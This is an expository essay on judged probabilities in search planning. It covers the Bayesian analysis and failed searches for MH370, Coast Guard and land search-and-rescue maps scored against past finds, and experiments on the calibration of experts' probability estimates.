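Unlike most of the searches that people cite in favour of judged probabilities, the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 has not found the wreck, although its analysts tested their method on flights whose routes they knew. The Boeing 777 disappeared on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Pieces of it have washed up on islands in the Indian Ocean and on the coast of Africa.

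### The satellite measurements

The crew sent their last radio message at 17:19 UTC, in the early hours of 8 March in Malaysia, and air traffic control lost the aircraft's transponder signal two minutes later. Military radar showed the aircraft turning back across the Malay Peninsula and flying north-west up the Strait of Malacca. The radar data give regular positions until 18:01:49 and one more at 18:22:12. For the next six hours, the only trace of the aircraft is a series of short exchanges between its satellite terminal and a ground station in Perth. The last exchange was at 00:19, probably just after the fuel ran out.

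These messages did not include a position, but the ground station logged the arrival time and frequency of each one. Its operators had adopted this practice after the loss of Air France 447 to help locate missing aircraft. Davey, Gordon and colleagues (2016) explain in *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* how they turned these logs into a probability map for the Australian government.

The arrival time depends on the distance between the aircraft and the satellite, so each timing places the aircraft on a circle on the Earth's surface. The team measured the errors on 20 earlier flights of the same aircraft and found a standard deviation of 29 microseconds for the most common type of message. A radio signal travels 8.7 km in that time, but the timing covers the trip to the aircraft and back, so the error in distance is half that, about 4.3 km. Searchers call the relevant part of the last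 circle the seventh arc.

The frequency depends on the motion of the aircraft relative to the satellite. *MH370 Burst Frequency Offset Analysis and Implications on Descent Rate at End-of-Flight* (2017) defines the reading as the difference between the expected frequency and the frequency received at the ground station. On the earlier flights, the in-flight errors had a standard deviation of 4.3 hertz, excluding outliers. The team assumed 7 hertz in its model because part of the error drifted unpredictably during flights. A single reading fixes the aircraft's speed only to within about 50 knots and its direction to within about 40 degrees.

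The timings alone fitted two families of routes, one north towards Asia and one south over the Indian Ocean, but the frequencies ruled out the northern routes. At 18:39 somebody on the ground tried to telephone the aircraft. Nobody answered, but the call left a frequency reading more than ten standard deviations from what any northerly track would have produced. A reading at 18:28 still fitted the heading seen on radar, so the aircraft must have turned south in the 11 minutes between.

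A classical statistician could accept the analysis up to this point, because it relies on measured errors and gives a confidence region along the arc. But the region is far too long to search. *How to find MH370?* (2018) estimates that the aircraft's maximum range shortens the possible arc by about 55%, but still considers the remainder unmanageable. To choose one stretch of the arc, analysts have to assume something about how the aircraft flew.

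### Simulated flights as the prior

Davey and colleagues expressed these assumptions as a prior over whole flights. Each simulated flight started from the radar position at 18:01:49, with a small random error, and continued under one of five autopilot modes. At random times the aircraft turned, climbed, descended or changed speed. The team took the small fluctuations in speed, heading and wind from flight logs. It had no comparable data on how often the aircraft would manoeuvre, so it drew the average time between manoeuvres from a Jeffreys prior between six minutes and ten hours.

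The program then compared each flight with the satellite readings and gave it a weight proportional to

e^(−½ × [(error₁/σ₁)² + (error₂/σ₂)² + …])

where each error is the difference between the recorded reading and the one that the simulated flight would have produced, and σ is the standard deviation for that type of reading. This is the likelihood of the readings, given the flight. A flight that misses one timing by 29 microseconds keeps 0.61 of the weight of a flight that matches it exactly. If it misses by 87 microseconds, it keeps only 0.01. The program dropped most flights with very low weights and branched the promising ones into several continuations.

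The readings outweighed the prior where they were informative. The probability that the average time between manoeuvres was more than an hour rose from 0.5 under the Jeffreys prior to 0.97 under the posterior. Nearly all the surviving flights turned south once and made no other significant turn after that. The prior had not pushed the result toward the area that Australia searched, since that area had a very low probability before the program used the readings.

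The position along the arc was less certain. Davey and colleagues tried many variations, including other priors for the manoeuvres and leaving out each measurement in turn, and found that only two assumptions changed the result significantly. One was the range of speeds, from Mach 0.73 to 0.84, which they set on expert advice so that the fuel would last. Slower flights end further north and faster ones further south. The other was what happened after the last message.

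The remaining judgments included giving the five autopilot modes equal probability and ignoring the numerical value of the last radar position. The team distrusted that position because it was at the limit of the radar's range.

### The final minutes

At 00:19 the aircraft was still in the air. Accident investigators at the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which ran the underwater search, judged how far it might have travelled before it hit the water. On their advice, Davey and colleagues spread the probability evenly out to 15 nautical miles around each simulated end point, then made it fall with a standard deviation of 30 nautical miles. With a pilot at the controls, the aircraft could have glided about 100 nautical miles, and allowing for that would have made the search area much larger. The width of the search area therefore depended on the judgment that a long controlled glide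 was unlikely.

Evidence for that judgment came later. The team had discarded the frequencies of the last two messages because the satellite terminal had just restarted. The ATSB's November 2016 update, *MH370* (2016), used readings from the same aircraft's earlier flights and from other restarts of its terminal to put limits on the error in these frequencies. Level flight would have given about 260 hertz, but the recorded values were 182 hertz and, eight seconds later, −2 hertz. Each 100 feet per minute of descent lowers the reading by 1.7 hertz. Even if every error is set to the limit that gives the slowest descent, the aircraft was falling at 3,800 feet per minute at the first message and 14,600 at the second.

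In the manufacturer's simulator, flights with such descents generally hit the water within 15 nautical miles of the arc. A recovered wing flap had probably been retracted, which was also evidence against a controlled ditching. The investigators warned that the simulator could not model leftover fuel, which might briefly restart an engine and change the aircraft's path.

### Tests on flights with known routes

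Davey and colleagues tested their method on six ordinary flights, four by the aircraft later lost as Flight 370 and two by other aircraft flying on the night of the accident. For each flight they drew ten sets of satellite messages, with the messages in each set spaced about an hour apart to imitate the sparse data from Flight 370. They ran the method on each set and compared the resulting map with the aircraft's true position.

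In all 60 tests, the true position lay within the map's 85% probability region. If the maps had been perfectly calibrated, this would be expected in about 51 tests. The team concluded that its maps were slightly too cautious, which it preferred to their being overconfident.

The 60 successes are weaker evidence that the maps were cautious than 60 independent successes would be. The ten tests on each flight shared a route, and the team found that their results were strongly correlated. For calibrated maps with no extra caution, the chance of 60 successes would be about 0.00006 (0.85⁶⁰) if all the tests were independent. If they amounted to only six independent tests, the chance would be about 0.38 (0.85⁶), and a run of successes would be unsurprising.

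The tests show that the method can follow an airliner for up to about eight hours on very little data. They could not check the assumptions that mattered most for Flight 370, because the team excluded the descent from every test flight and all six crews were flying normally. As a further check, the team started the simulation of Flight 370 at 17:01, before the aircraft turned back, and left out the radar data. The resulting map covered the same broad region but extended further north.

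### Debris as a likelihood

On 29 July 2015, 508 days after the crash, a flaperon (a control surface from the wing) washed up on the island of Réunion. Davey and colleagues multiplied it into the map as a likelihood:

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × probability that debris from x reaches Réunion after 508 days

The team estimated the last factor from drifting buoys that oceanographers have tracked for 30 years. For each part of the ocean, they divided the density of buoys that went on to reach Réunion in about 508 days by the density of all buoys there. Without this division, areas would have seemed more likely crash sites simply because they had more buoys. There were too few complete tracks, so the team made artificial ones by joining pieces of tracks that passed close to each other. The flaperon moved the map only very slightly north, because debris from many places could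 have reached the same island after so long at sea.

The absence of other debris at that time was also evidence. The team wrote down a formula for its likelihood, which required the expected number of floating pieces and the chance that somebody would identify a piece that washed ashore. They could not specify either number with any confidence, so even as committed Bayesians they left this evidence out of the calculation and discussed it only in words. But they had accepted a distribution chosen by investigators for the final descent.

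### The 2016 review

By late 2016, people had found more than 20 pieces of debris, and the sonar search was nearly finished. That November, the ATSB brought the experts together in Canberra for a meeting recorded in its First Principles Review, *MH370* (2016). The experts combined the satellite map with the results of the failed search and a new drift study by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

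The ATSB first removed the searched areas from the map, which left one promising area to the north and another to the south. The failed search also changed the probabilities of the autopilot modes. Two of them, in which the aircraft holds a fixed track over the ground or flies towards a programmed point, mostly led to the south, where sonar had found nothing. The other three led further north and so became more likely. Experienced pilots told the meeting that crews usually fly this aircraft either towards a programmed point or on a constant magnetic heading. Because the search in the south had failed, their advice favoured constant magnetic heading, which led further north.

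CSIRO had built replica flaperons and measured how they drifted. It then simulated debris from starting points along the arc and compared the results with the arrival times of pieces found around the western Indian Ocean, the lack of finds in Australia, and the surface search of March and April 2014, which had found no debris. Debris from south of 39°S should have reached Australia, while the surface search would probably have spotted debris from between 32°S and 25°S. A starting point near 35°S fitted best. Multiplying the map by the drift likelihood made the southern area much less probable.

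The experts also narrowed the strip from 40 nautical miles on each side of the arc to 25. This left about 25,000 km² between 32.5°S and 36°S. They concluded that if a search there failed, they would have no promising areas left.

The review questionably removed the searched areas completely, even though the ATSB put the confidence of detection at just over 95%. Suppose an area had a 0.9 probability of containing the wreckage before the search. After a failed search with a detection probability of 0.95, its probability should still be 0.045/0.145, or about 0.31, rather than zero.

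Radiant Physics' *Important Questions About “Most Likely” MH370 Crash Site* objected that the drift model presented in December 2016 had not predicted the flaperon's arrival on Réunion. The flaperon was the first and best-known piece of debris, so the model's failure to predict its arrival weakens the case for the site at 35°S.

### The searches and their results

The first underwater search ran from October 2014 to January 2017. The ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017) reports that sonar covered more than 120,000 km². Analysts marked 661 objects of interest, and the searchers examined the 82 most promising, which included four shipwrecks but no aircraft. Only part of this search tested the map of Davey and colleagues. Analysts had moved the priority area south in October 2014, and the full map guided the ships only from November 2015.

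According to The Strategist, mathematicians gave the zone proposed by the review at least an 85% chance of containing the aircraft, and searching it would have cost another $50 million. Creedy reported in *Updated* (2016) that Australia's transport minister, Darren Chester, thought the zone was not specific enough. By the reasoning about implied priors, a government that declined to pay either valued the discovery at less than about $59 million or did not accept the 85% estimate.

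According to the ATSB's *MH370 search overview*, the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity then agreed with Malaysia to search for no fee unless it found the aircraft, and began in January 2018 just north of the earlier area. The company had covered about 112,000 km² by the end of May, according to press reports at the time, and found nothing.

The company returned in 2025 under a new agreement for 15,000 km². It had covered about half of that when it stopped in January 2026, again without finding the aircraft. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reports that the search resumed on 6 December 2026 and will take 60 days in total, with interruptions. The remaining area is 7,428.54 km², and the contract lasts until 30 June 2027. The transport ministry said technical assessments had identified the target area as the most probable one, but gave no probability.

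| Search | Area | Probability claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 to January 2017 | Over 120,000 km² | Map with 90%, 95% and 99% regions from late 2015 | Nothing found |
| January to May 2018 | About 112,000 km² | At least 85% for the 25,000 km² proposed in 2016 | Nothing found |
| 2025 to January 2026 | About 7,570 of 15,000 km² | No figure | Nothing found |
| From 6 December 2026 | Remaining 7,430 km² | "Highest probability", no figure | Under way |

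A no-find, no-fee contract resembles a bet. If a search costs $10 million and the fee is $50 million, a company that cares only about money should accept when it thinks the chance of success is above 20%. But a company may also want publicity or a chance to test its equipment, so its willingness to search is only weak evidence that it trusts the map.

### What the failures say about the map

A probability map updated after a failed search looks as certain as the old one, even if the assumptions behind both were wrong. An analyst can learn whether to trust the map only if they assign a probability to the possibility that those assumptions are wrong.

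The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for Flight 370. Suppose a sound map gives the search zone a probability of 0.9, and sonar would detect a wreck there with probability 0.95. The chance of finding nothing is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. If the map is unsound, suppose that the zone really has a probability of 0.2. The chance of finding nothing is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.81. An analyst who began with a 20% doubt about the map should now have a doubt of

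0.2 × 0.81 / (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.145) = 0.58

The search's failure is 5.6 times as probable if the map is unsound as if it is sound, so even an analyst who initially put the probability of an unsound map at 5% should now put it at 23%.

This doubt should also have lowered expectations for the next search. Suppose the zone proposed in 2016 had an 85% chance of containing the wreck if the map was sound and, as before, a 20% chance if it was unsound. With a 58% doubt about the map, the probability that the wreck was in the new zone was 0.42 × 0.85 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 47%. If sonar then covered the whole zone and again found nothing, the doubt would rise to 85%.

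The 2016 map did more than rescale the old one. It included the drift study and new evidence about the descent, which could have corrected earlier mistakes, so the starting doubt might have been lower than 58%. But both maps relied on the same satellite readings and much the same model of flight. An error in either would have affected both searches, so the second failure is evidence against the model as well as the zone.

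The prior probability of 0.2 that the map is unsound is itself a judgment. It cannot be calculated from a model, because "unsound" covers every way the assumptions could be wrong. A classical statistician could do without this prior and treat the first failure as a test of the map. The p-value would be 0.145, too high to reject the map at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the map is sound, the two failures have probabilities of 0.145 and 0.19, and a joint probability of 0.028. Both schools would therefore have more reason to question the map after 2018 than after 2017.

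### Wrong assumptions, missed wreckage or bad luck

The same illustrative numbers divide the first failure among its possible explanations.

| Explanation | Probability before rescaling | After the failed search |
|---|---|---|
| The map was unsound and the wreck is outside the zone | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 | 0.58 |
| The map was sound and the wreck is outside the zone | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.080 | 0.29 |
| The wreck is in the zone and the searchers missed it | (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) × 0.05 = 0.038 | 0.14 |

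How strongly the failed search counts against the map depends on how much one trusts the sonar. If the detection probability was 0.8, the chance that the searchers missed the wreck rises to 39%, and the doubt about the map falls from 58% to 43%.

The ATSB had good reasons for its confidence. Every search vessel had to show that its sonar could detect five targets on an undersea test range before it left for the search area, and several teams checked the images independently. The debris field of Air France 447 measured about 600 by 200 metres, and in the main search area only 0.19% of the seabed lay in coverage gaps larger than 200 by 200 metres. A further 1% had terrain that could hide wreckage from the sonar. But the test range was 650 metres deep, and parts of the search area were far deeper. The searchers also judged 579 of the 661 objects from sonar images alone, and experts can mistake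 an image of the right wreck for rock, as they did in the search for the *Central America*.

A second scan with different equipment would directly test this explanation. On the illustrative numbers, it would have a 13% chance of finding the wreck if the two scans' errors were independent, and a lower chance if a ridge that hid the wreck from the first scan could also hide it from the second. Re-examining the existing images would cost much less and would test whether analysts had failed to recognize the wreck.

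If the map was sound and the searchers were unlucky, the wreck should lie in the next most probable places. These include the outer edges of the strip north of 36°S, where the first search reached only 10 to 21 nautical miles from the arc. Searching outwards from there would test both this explanation and the assumption that the aircraft fell steeply. A wreck 60 nautical miles from the arc would suggest that somebody was flying the aircraft at the end.

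Other errors could have put the search on the wrong part of the arc. *How to find MH370?* uses the same satellite data to propose a small zone near Christmas Island, more than 2,000 km north of the area that Australia searched. The debris counts against this proposal, since CSIRO concluded that wreckage from north of 25°S would probably have reached Africa in 2014, and nobody found any there that year. New debris could test other proposals in the same way, without relying on any model of the flight.

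If searches of new areas also fail, the map will be harder to believe and it will be more likely that the earlier searchers missed the wreck, but investigators still won't know which assumption is wrong. Finding the wreck would let them tell these explanations apart, because they could look up its position on the map that Davey and colleagues published. If sonar had already covered that position, the searchers must have missed the wreck. An unsearched position with moderate probability on the map would suggest bad luck, and one with almost no probability would suggest a wrong assumption.

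## Routine search and rescue, where past cases supply frequencies

The search for one missing airliner cannot show whether a map was wrong or the searchers were unlucky, but most searches are less unusual. The US National Park Service alone carried out 4,080 search and rescue operations in one year (Sava, Twardy and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models*). With that many cases, agencies can count where people turn up and compare many maps with where people were found, which gives classical statisticians the checkable error rates they ask for.

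### The Coast Guard's planning program

US Coast Guard officers began applying search theory around 1957, using a simplified method they could work through by hand. In 1974 the Coast Guard added CASP (Computer Assisted Search Planning), which simulated the possible movements of a lost vessel. Frost and Stone complained that CASP was so dated by 2001 that the Coast Guard had better tools for predicting the path of an oil spill than for saving lives. Its successor, SAROPS (Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System), went into service in January 2007. In *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*, Kratzke, Stone and Frost describe the program as it stood in 2010.

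The officer first defines one or more scenarios. If a crew radioed its position, the program samples starting points and times from normal distributions around the report. If the officer knows only the general area, the officer draws a polygon and the program spreads the starting points evenly over it. For a voyage, the officer marks areas, and the program samples routes through them and picks a random moment on each route for the accident.

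The officer can also mark a hazard, a place and time where trouble is more likely, and give it an intensity of 3, 5 or 10. The intensity multiplies the chance of an accident per hour. If a boat spends two hours of a nine-hour trip in a hazard of intensity 5, the program puts the accident there with probability

5 × 2 / (5 × 2 + 7) = 0.59

instead of 2/9, or 0.22. Finally, the officer gives each scenario a weight.

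Each scenario has up to 10,000 particles, the simulated positions that Metron also used for Flight 447. Here, each particle drifts with the current after the accident, while the wind pushes it downwind and somewhat to one side. Wind moves a life raft much more than a swimmer, so each particle also has an object type, drawn from probabilities that the officer sets. Together, the particles form a joint distribution over location and type.

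After an unsuccessful search flight, the program reweights the particles as in the Flight 447 calculation, using a separate curve for each type of object to show how detection probability varies with distance. Suppose a raft and a swimmer are equally likely, and a flight over the whole area would have spotted a raft with probability 0.8 and a swimmer with probability 0.2. If the flight finds nothing, the probability of a raft falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the map shifts towards the places where the current would have carried a swimmer. The program then proposes a search rectangle for each aircraft and vessel, looking for the arrangement with the highest probability of success.

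The drift rates and detection curves are the most objective inputs. Frost and Stone report that the Coast Guard's research centre had spent 25 years improving drift predictions and testing sensors under operational conditions. The officer supplies the scenario weights, the hazard intensities and the odds of a raft rather than a swimmer. An officer could base these on records of similar cases, but the program accepts any numbers. It also treats each leg of a flight as an independent chance of detection, which overstates the effectiveness of repeated passes if a factor such as poor visibility affects them all. Kratzke and colleagues explain how the program makes its maps but don't report how often the maps have been right.

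### From lost-person records to a map

Planners at sea can rely on the physics of drift, but no comparable physics describes how lost people walk. Land searchers were also slow to use search theory. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, concluded that nobody appeared to have applied it comprehensively on land. Land searchers do, however, have a large number of past cases.

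William Syrotuck, an operations researcher, published distance statistics in 1976 from just over 200 cases in New York and Washington states. He put everyone over 65 in one category, but Robert Koester, a search commander in Virginia, noticed that people with dementia behaved differently from other older people. *Determining Probabilistic Spatial Patterns of Lost Persons and their Detection Characteristics* (Koester, 2018) recounts a study in which people with dementia had travelled an average of 0.9 km from where they were last seen, and other older people 2.6 km. A circle with the larger radius has about eight times the area.

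Koester later built the International Search and Rescue Incident Database. It held 50,692 incidents when he published the handbook *Lost Person Behavior* in 2008, and nearly 150,000 by 2018. The handbook divides lost people into 41 categories, such as hikers and people with dementia. For each category, it gives the distances within which searchers found 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the people. Where there are enough cases, it gives separate figures for different terrain and climate.

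The planner maps these distances as circles around the initial planning point, usually where somebody last saw the person. For hikers in dry mountains, the radii are in a ratio of roughly 1:2:4:12. The innermost circle and the first two rings around it each hold a quarter of the probability, but each covers more ground than the one before. Probability per square kilometre in the first ring is therefore a third of that in the innermost circle, and in the second ring a twelfth. In the third ring, which holds 20% of the probability, it is about 1/160. This prior strongly favours the centre, yet all its numbers are frequencies that a classical statistician can accept.

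### The Mattson consensus

Koester nevertheless calls the Mattson consensus, a 1976 method for combining planners' opinions, the most common way to assign the first probabilities on land. Hill (2012) describes the procedure in *Cognition in the woods*. The planning team divides the search area into segments, and each planner gives a percentage to every segment and to the "rest of the world", everywhere outside the search area. The team averages these percentages to form a linear pool, then updates the result by Bayes' rule after each failed search. Planners are supposed to use the distance statistics as well as their experience, and they can also include facts that no database holds, such as where a hunter had agreed to meet his partner.

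The probability assigned to the rest of the world matters a great deal. Hill thinks the most common reason searches drag on is that the person has left the search area and the planners have not extended it soon enough. Suppose a team searches its whole area with a detection probability of 0.8 and finds nobody. A starting probability of 5% for the rest of the world rises to 21%, while one of 20% rises to 56%, in which case the team should probably look further out.

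Hill tested how planners choose such numbers by showing 32 of them a map and a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. Half of them first estimated the probability that the hunter had left the search area, at 19% on average, and then the probability of each of five ways he could have left. Those five estimates added up to 72% on average. The other planners estimated the probability that he was in each of five segments inside the area, and their estimates added up to 107%, although they had given the area as a whole only 82%. A team can rescale its percentages to 100%, but the result still depends on which possibilities it listed separately. Averaging the planners' estimates doesn't remove a bias they share. Because the hunter was fictional, the experiment can't show which estimates were more accurate.

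The updates also depend on detection probabilities, which are hard to estimate on land. Koester cites a 1974 experiment in which searchers spaced 30.5 metres apart detected an "unconscious" person 51% of the time by day and 19% at night. *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, published in June 2026, still describes common assumptions about how searchers move and coordinate as often oversimplified or untested.

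### Scoring maps against finds

Charles Twardy, Koester and their colleagues created MapScore, a public website for testing probability maps on real cases. A participant saw the planning point and the details of a case, submitted a map, and then learned where searchers had found the person. Each map covered a square 25 km wide, divided into N pixels. If n pixels had a higher probability than the one where the person was, and m had the same probability, then

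r = (n + m/2) / N

R = 1 − 2r

A perfect map scores 1, a blank map scores 0 and the worst possible map scores −1. r is the share of the square that searchers would expect to cover before finding the person if they checked the pixels in the map's ranked order and never missed anyone.

Sava and colleagues scored three kinds of map on 376 cases: 199 from Yosemite National Park, 89 from New York and 88 from Arizona. The first was the ring map. The second used watersheds, which are areas separated by ridges, and based the probabilities on how many ridges people had crossed. The third combined the two.

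| Map | All cases | Arizona | New York | Yosemite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rings | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Watersheds | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Rings and watersheds | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

A score of 0.78 means that searchers following the rings would cover 11% of the square on average, compared with 50% without a map. Adding watersheds reduces this to about 10%. The improvement was statistically significant, but the team derived the combined map's probabilities from 355 cases in the same collection and doesn't describe setting any cases aside for testing. The map's advantage may therefore be smaller in new cases.

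R is also limited as a test of probabilities because it uses only their order. A map that gives the correct segment 90% scores the same as one that gives it 30% if both rank the same pixels above and below it. A planner needs the actual percentages to divide effort between segments and decide when to look outside the search area.

The counts that Sava and colleagues published allow a rough check of the circles' calibration. Of the 355 people, searchers found 53% inside the 50% circle, 69% inside the 75% circle and 91% inside the 95% circle. These results are fairly close to the stated percentages, but 33 people were outside the 95% circle when about 18 were expected. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Search planners in these regions could correct the error by widening the outer circles, without settling whether the percentages are beliefs or frequencies.

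Sava and colleagues did not score maps drawn by planners, although the MapScore website accepted them. Scoring consensus maps and ring maps on the same cases would have tested directly whether judgment improves on the frequencies. MapScore's organisers later suspended the site because few people used it, but they have released some of the cases.

More complex models have not yet clearly outperformed the rings. Hashimoto, Heintzman and colleagues (2022), in *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior*, simulated hikers who choose at each step between six behaviours, such as following a trail or keeping to one direction. For each of 65 real cases, the team fitted the mix of behaviours to the other 64 and tested it on that case. In 58.5% of the cases, the fitted mix outperformed at least 95% of the 462 mixes the team had tried.

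That is a stricter test than scoring a model on the cases used to build it, but the results can't be compared with those of the rings. The team excluded everyone found within 1 km of the planning point, where a ring map is often most accurate. It also scored each simulated hiker by how close it came, at any point in 100 hours of walking, to where the real person was found. A simulated hiker can pass near the right place and end up far from it, so a good score does not mean that a map of final positions would be accurate.

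In *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue Using An Agent-Based Approach*, Ewers, Anderson and Thomson (2024) simulated hikers on the Scottish island of Arran who headed for paths, buildings, trees or water. They compared the terrain where the simulated hikers ended up with the terrain where searchers had found 130 real hikers. None of the simulated hikers aimed for open ground, yet 38% ended up there, close to the real figure of 41%. The results for buildings and trees were much less accurate. This comparison tests whether the model puts people in the right kind of terrain, which is much easier than predicting their exact location.

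There is also weak evidence that the statistics shorten searches. Koester reports an unpublished survey in which a hundred American search managers estimated how much time they saved by using his data and the standard first tasks based on it. The average estimate was 50%. The managers relied on memory, and the survey did not compare similar searches planned with and without the data.

### What the records leave to judgment

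A planner with thousands of past cases still has to decide which ones apply. Ewers and colleagues point out that the 95% radius for children aged 12 to 15 is 5.65 times the radius for those aged 10 to 12, which makes the search area 32 times as large. A planner looking for a 12-year-old must choose one category or average the two, and averaging requires weights, as it did for the Flight 447 scenarios. Planners face the same problem when an older person may have early dementia. Choosing the nine accidents for the Flight 447 analysis involved a similar decision, but land searchers can at least check later how well each category predicted where people were found.

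The planner also chooses the starting point. Ewers and colleagues allow for an error of about 100 metres in the reported position, because rescue teams record it to the nearest map square. This allowance doesn't cover the possibility that a witness saw a different hiker, in which case every circle would be in the wrong place.

The database also cannot establish that the present case is typical. dbS-SAR's *Limitations of ISRID Statistics*, a chapter of Koester's handbook, explains that the statistics do not account for local history, terrain analysis or the points where a person had to choose a route. Hikers in a particular forest may keep making the same wrong turn, and a planner who knows this has good reason to depart from the rings. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) notes that most prediction models still focus on particular categories of people, and that researchers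 have done little to include information unique to a case.

Frequencies from small categories are also unstable. In Koester's study of 42 people with dementia, 46% of those found after more than 24 hours had died, compared with 32% in a later study of 87.

Operating records can show how accurate a kind of map is on average, but the average may be a poor guide to its accuracy in the cases where planners most need a map. Sava and colleagues report that over 90% of searches end within a few hours, after routine checks of the most likely places. If a map scored 0.85 in nine cases out of ten and 0.15 in the tenth, its average would be 0.78, the same as the rings achieved, though it would be almost useless in the hard case. Agencies can score the hard cases separately, but there are fewer of them.

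Koester and a colleague studied 260 aircraft that disappeared in the United States between 2002 and 2008, of which 216 had left a radar record. Half of those lay within 0.8 nautical miles of the last radar position, and 5% lay more than 45.4 nautical miles away. These figures make an excellent prior for similar aircraft. For Flight 370, they would have put half the probability within a nautical mile of its last radar position, near the Strait of Malacca. But satellite messages showed that the aircraft had flown on for about six more hours, which was the reason to reject that prior.

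## Experiments on eliciting probabilities from experts

Search agencies can check a ring map against thousands of finds, but not a weight of 0.35 for one scenario in one search. They can instead test the people who supply such weights. Psychologists have long tested people's probability judgments by asking about quantities whose true values the researchers could look up.

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips explain in *Calibration of probabilities* (1982) why such tests need many questions. One false statement does not discredit a person who gave it a probability of 0.7. But if the person gave 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 were true, something is wrong with the probabilities. Robin Hogarth concluded in a 1975 review that people are poorly suited to stating probability distributions because they take in information selectively and can handle only a little at a time.

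### Turning a judgment into a distribution

Interviewers usually ask an expert for a few *fractiles*, which are values that the true quantity has a stated chance of falling below. They rarely ask the expert to draw a whole probability curve.

Suppose a search team needs a prior for how far debris drifted in five days. An interviewer asks an oceanographer for the median, the distance that the true drift is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the oceanographer says 60 km. The interviewer then asks which distance would split the range below 60 km into two equally likely parts, and which would do the same for the range above it. The oceanographer says 45 km and 80 km. These are the quartiles, so the range from 45 to 80 km should have a probability of one half.

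The team then fits a curve. Because 45/60 equals 60/80, the quartiles are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the distance) passes through all three points. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.674 standard deviations from its centre, so

σ = ln(80/60) / 0.674 = 0.427

and the 5% and 95% points are 60 × e^(±1.645σ), or 30 and 121 km.

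The interviewer reports these implications to the oceanographer, who never mentioned 121 km, and asks whether there is really only one chance in 20 that the debris drifted farther than that. The oceanographer remembers a strong eddy in the area and thinks the chance is nearer one in eight. Moving the quartiles to 40 and 90 km raises this chance to 12% and widens the 90% range to 22–161 km.

Three points barely constrain the tails of the curve. A log-Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, also passes through 45, 60 and 80 km, but its 95% point is 369 km. In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley lists work with the statistician Anthony O'Hagan that treats the elicited distribution itself as uncertain.

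An interviewer can also combine judgment with counts. *Judgments of Probability and Utility for Decision Making* (Peterson, 1972) describes a case in which US Navy analysts had to judge whether a submarine leaving the Mediterranean was nuclear-powered. Five of the six similar submarines they had seen before were nuclear. Setting these counts aside, an analyst thought every proportion of nuclear submarines equally likely, which has the same effect as having seen one submarine of each type. Adding the real counts gives six nuclear submarines and two others, or a prior of 0.75 that the submarine was nuclear.

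The analysts then judged how probable each new report was for each type of submarine. For example, they considered one political event certain to occur with a nuclear submarine and 50% likely with a conventional one, and they put their chance of noticing it, if it occurred, at 60%. They therefore had a 40% chance of not observing the event with a nuclear submarine and a 70% chance with a conventional one. They did not observe it, and this lowered the odds of a nuclear submarine from about 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The Air France team reasoned similarly when it separated the chance that a beacon survived from the chance of hearing it.

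### How often the truth lies inside the stated range

In a 1969 draft paper, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested probability distributions elicited from students in courses at Harvard Business School who knew the basics of decision analysis. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes this work and the studies that followed. Each student stated five fractiles for each of ten quantities. In one group, the outer two were the 1% and 99% points, which should enclose 98% of the true values, but 46% fell outside. Another group gave limits that were supposed to have one chance in 1,000 of being too high or too low, and 40% of the true values fell outside them.

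Larger studies of people who forecast for a living have found the same bias. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey) collected more than 13,300 probability distributions for stock market returns from company executives over ten years. *Learning to be overprecise* (Merkle and Schreiber, 2024) analysed over 40,000 interval forecasts that financial professionals made over 20 years, and Merkle (2023) gives their average success rate. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports even worse results from a laboratory experiment on estimation.

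| Study | Participants | Stated probability of the range | True values inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, two groups before feedback | Students | 98% | 61% |
| The same groups after feedback | Students | 98% | 77% |
| Brown (1973) | People given past data for each question | 98% | 58% |
| Staël von Holstein (1971) | Weather forecasters, up to five days ahead | 98% | 70% |
| Murphy and Winkler, two experiments | Weather forecasters, next day's high temperature | 75% | 73% and 79% |
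| Ben-David and colleagues | Company executives | 80% | 36% |
| Merkle | Financial professionals | 90% | 42% |
| *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* | Laboratory participants | 90% | 30% to 35% |

Brown's experiment gives classical statisticians their best evidence here. Every question came with extensive historical data, such as eight years of the consumer price index. For 11 of the 14 questions, a participant who used the lowest and highest past values as limits would have had no surprises. The participants had this objective information and still did worse than that mechanical rule.

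The forecasters who predicted the next day's temperature show that good calibration is possible. They had stated probabilities on the job for years and learned the result a day later. Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. In an experiment by Gordon Pitz, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value a third of the time. The ranges contained it 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, so they were too wide on the most familiar subject.

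### Why the ranges are too narrow

One explanation, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is that people start with a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found a more specific fault. They asked, for example, how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. Commutes vary, and most participants also didn't know exactly how they vary in Philadelphia. The participants knew that their knowledge was poor but didn't know how to allow for it, and they gave distributions roughly as concentrated as the real ones. That would be right for someone who knew the real distribution, but anyone else needs a wider one, because its centre may be in the wrong place.

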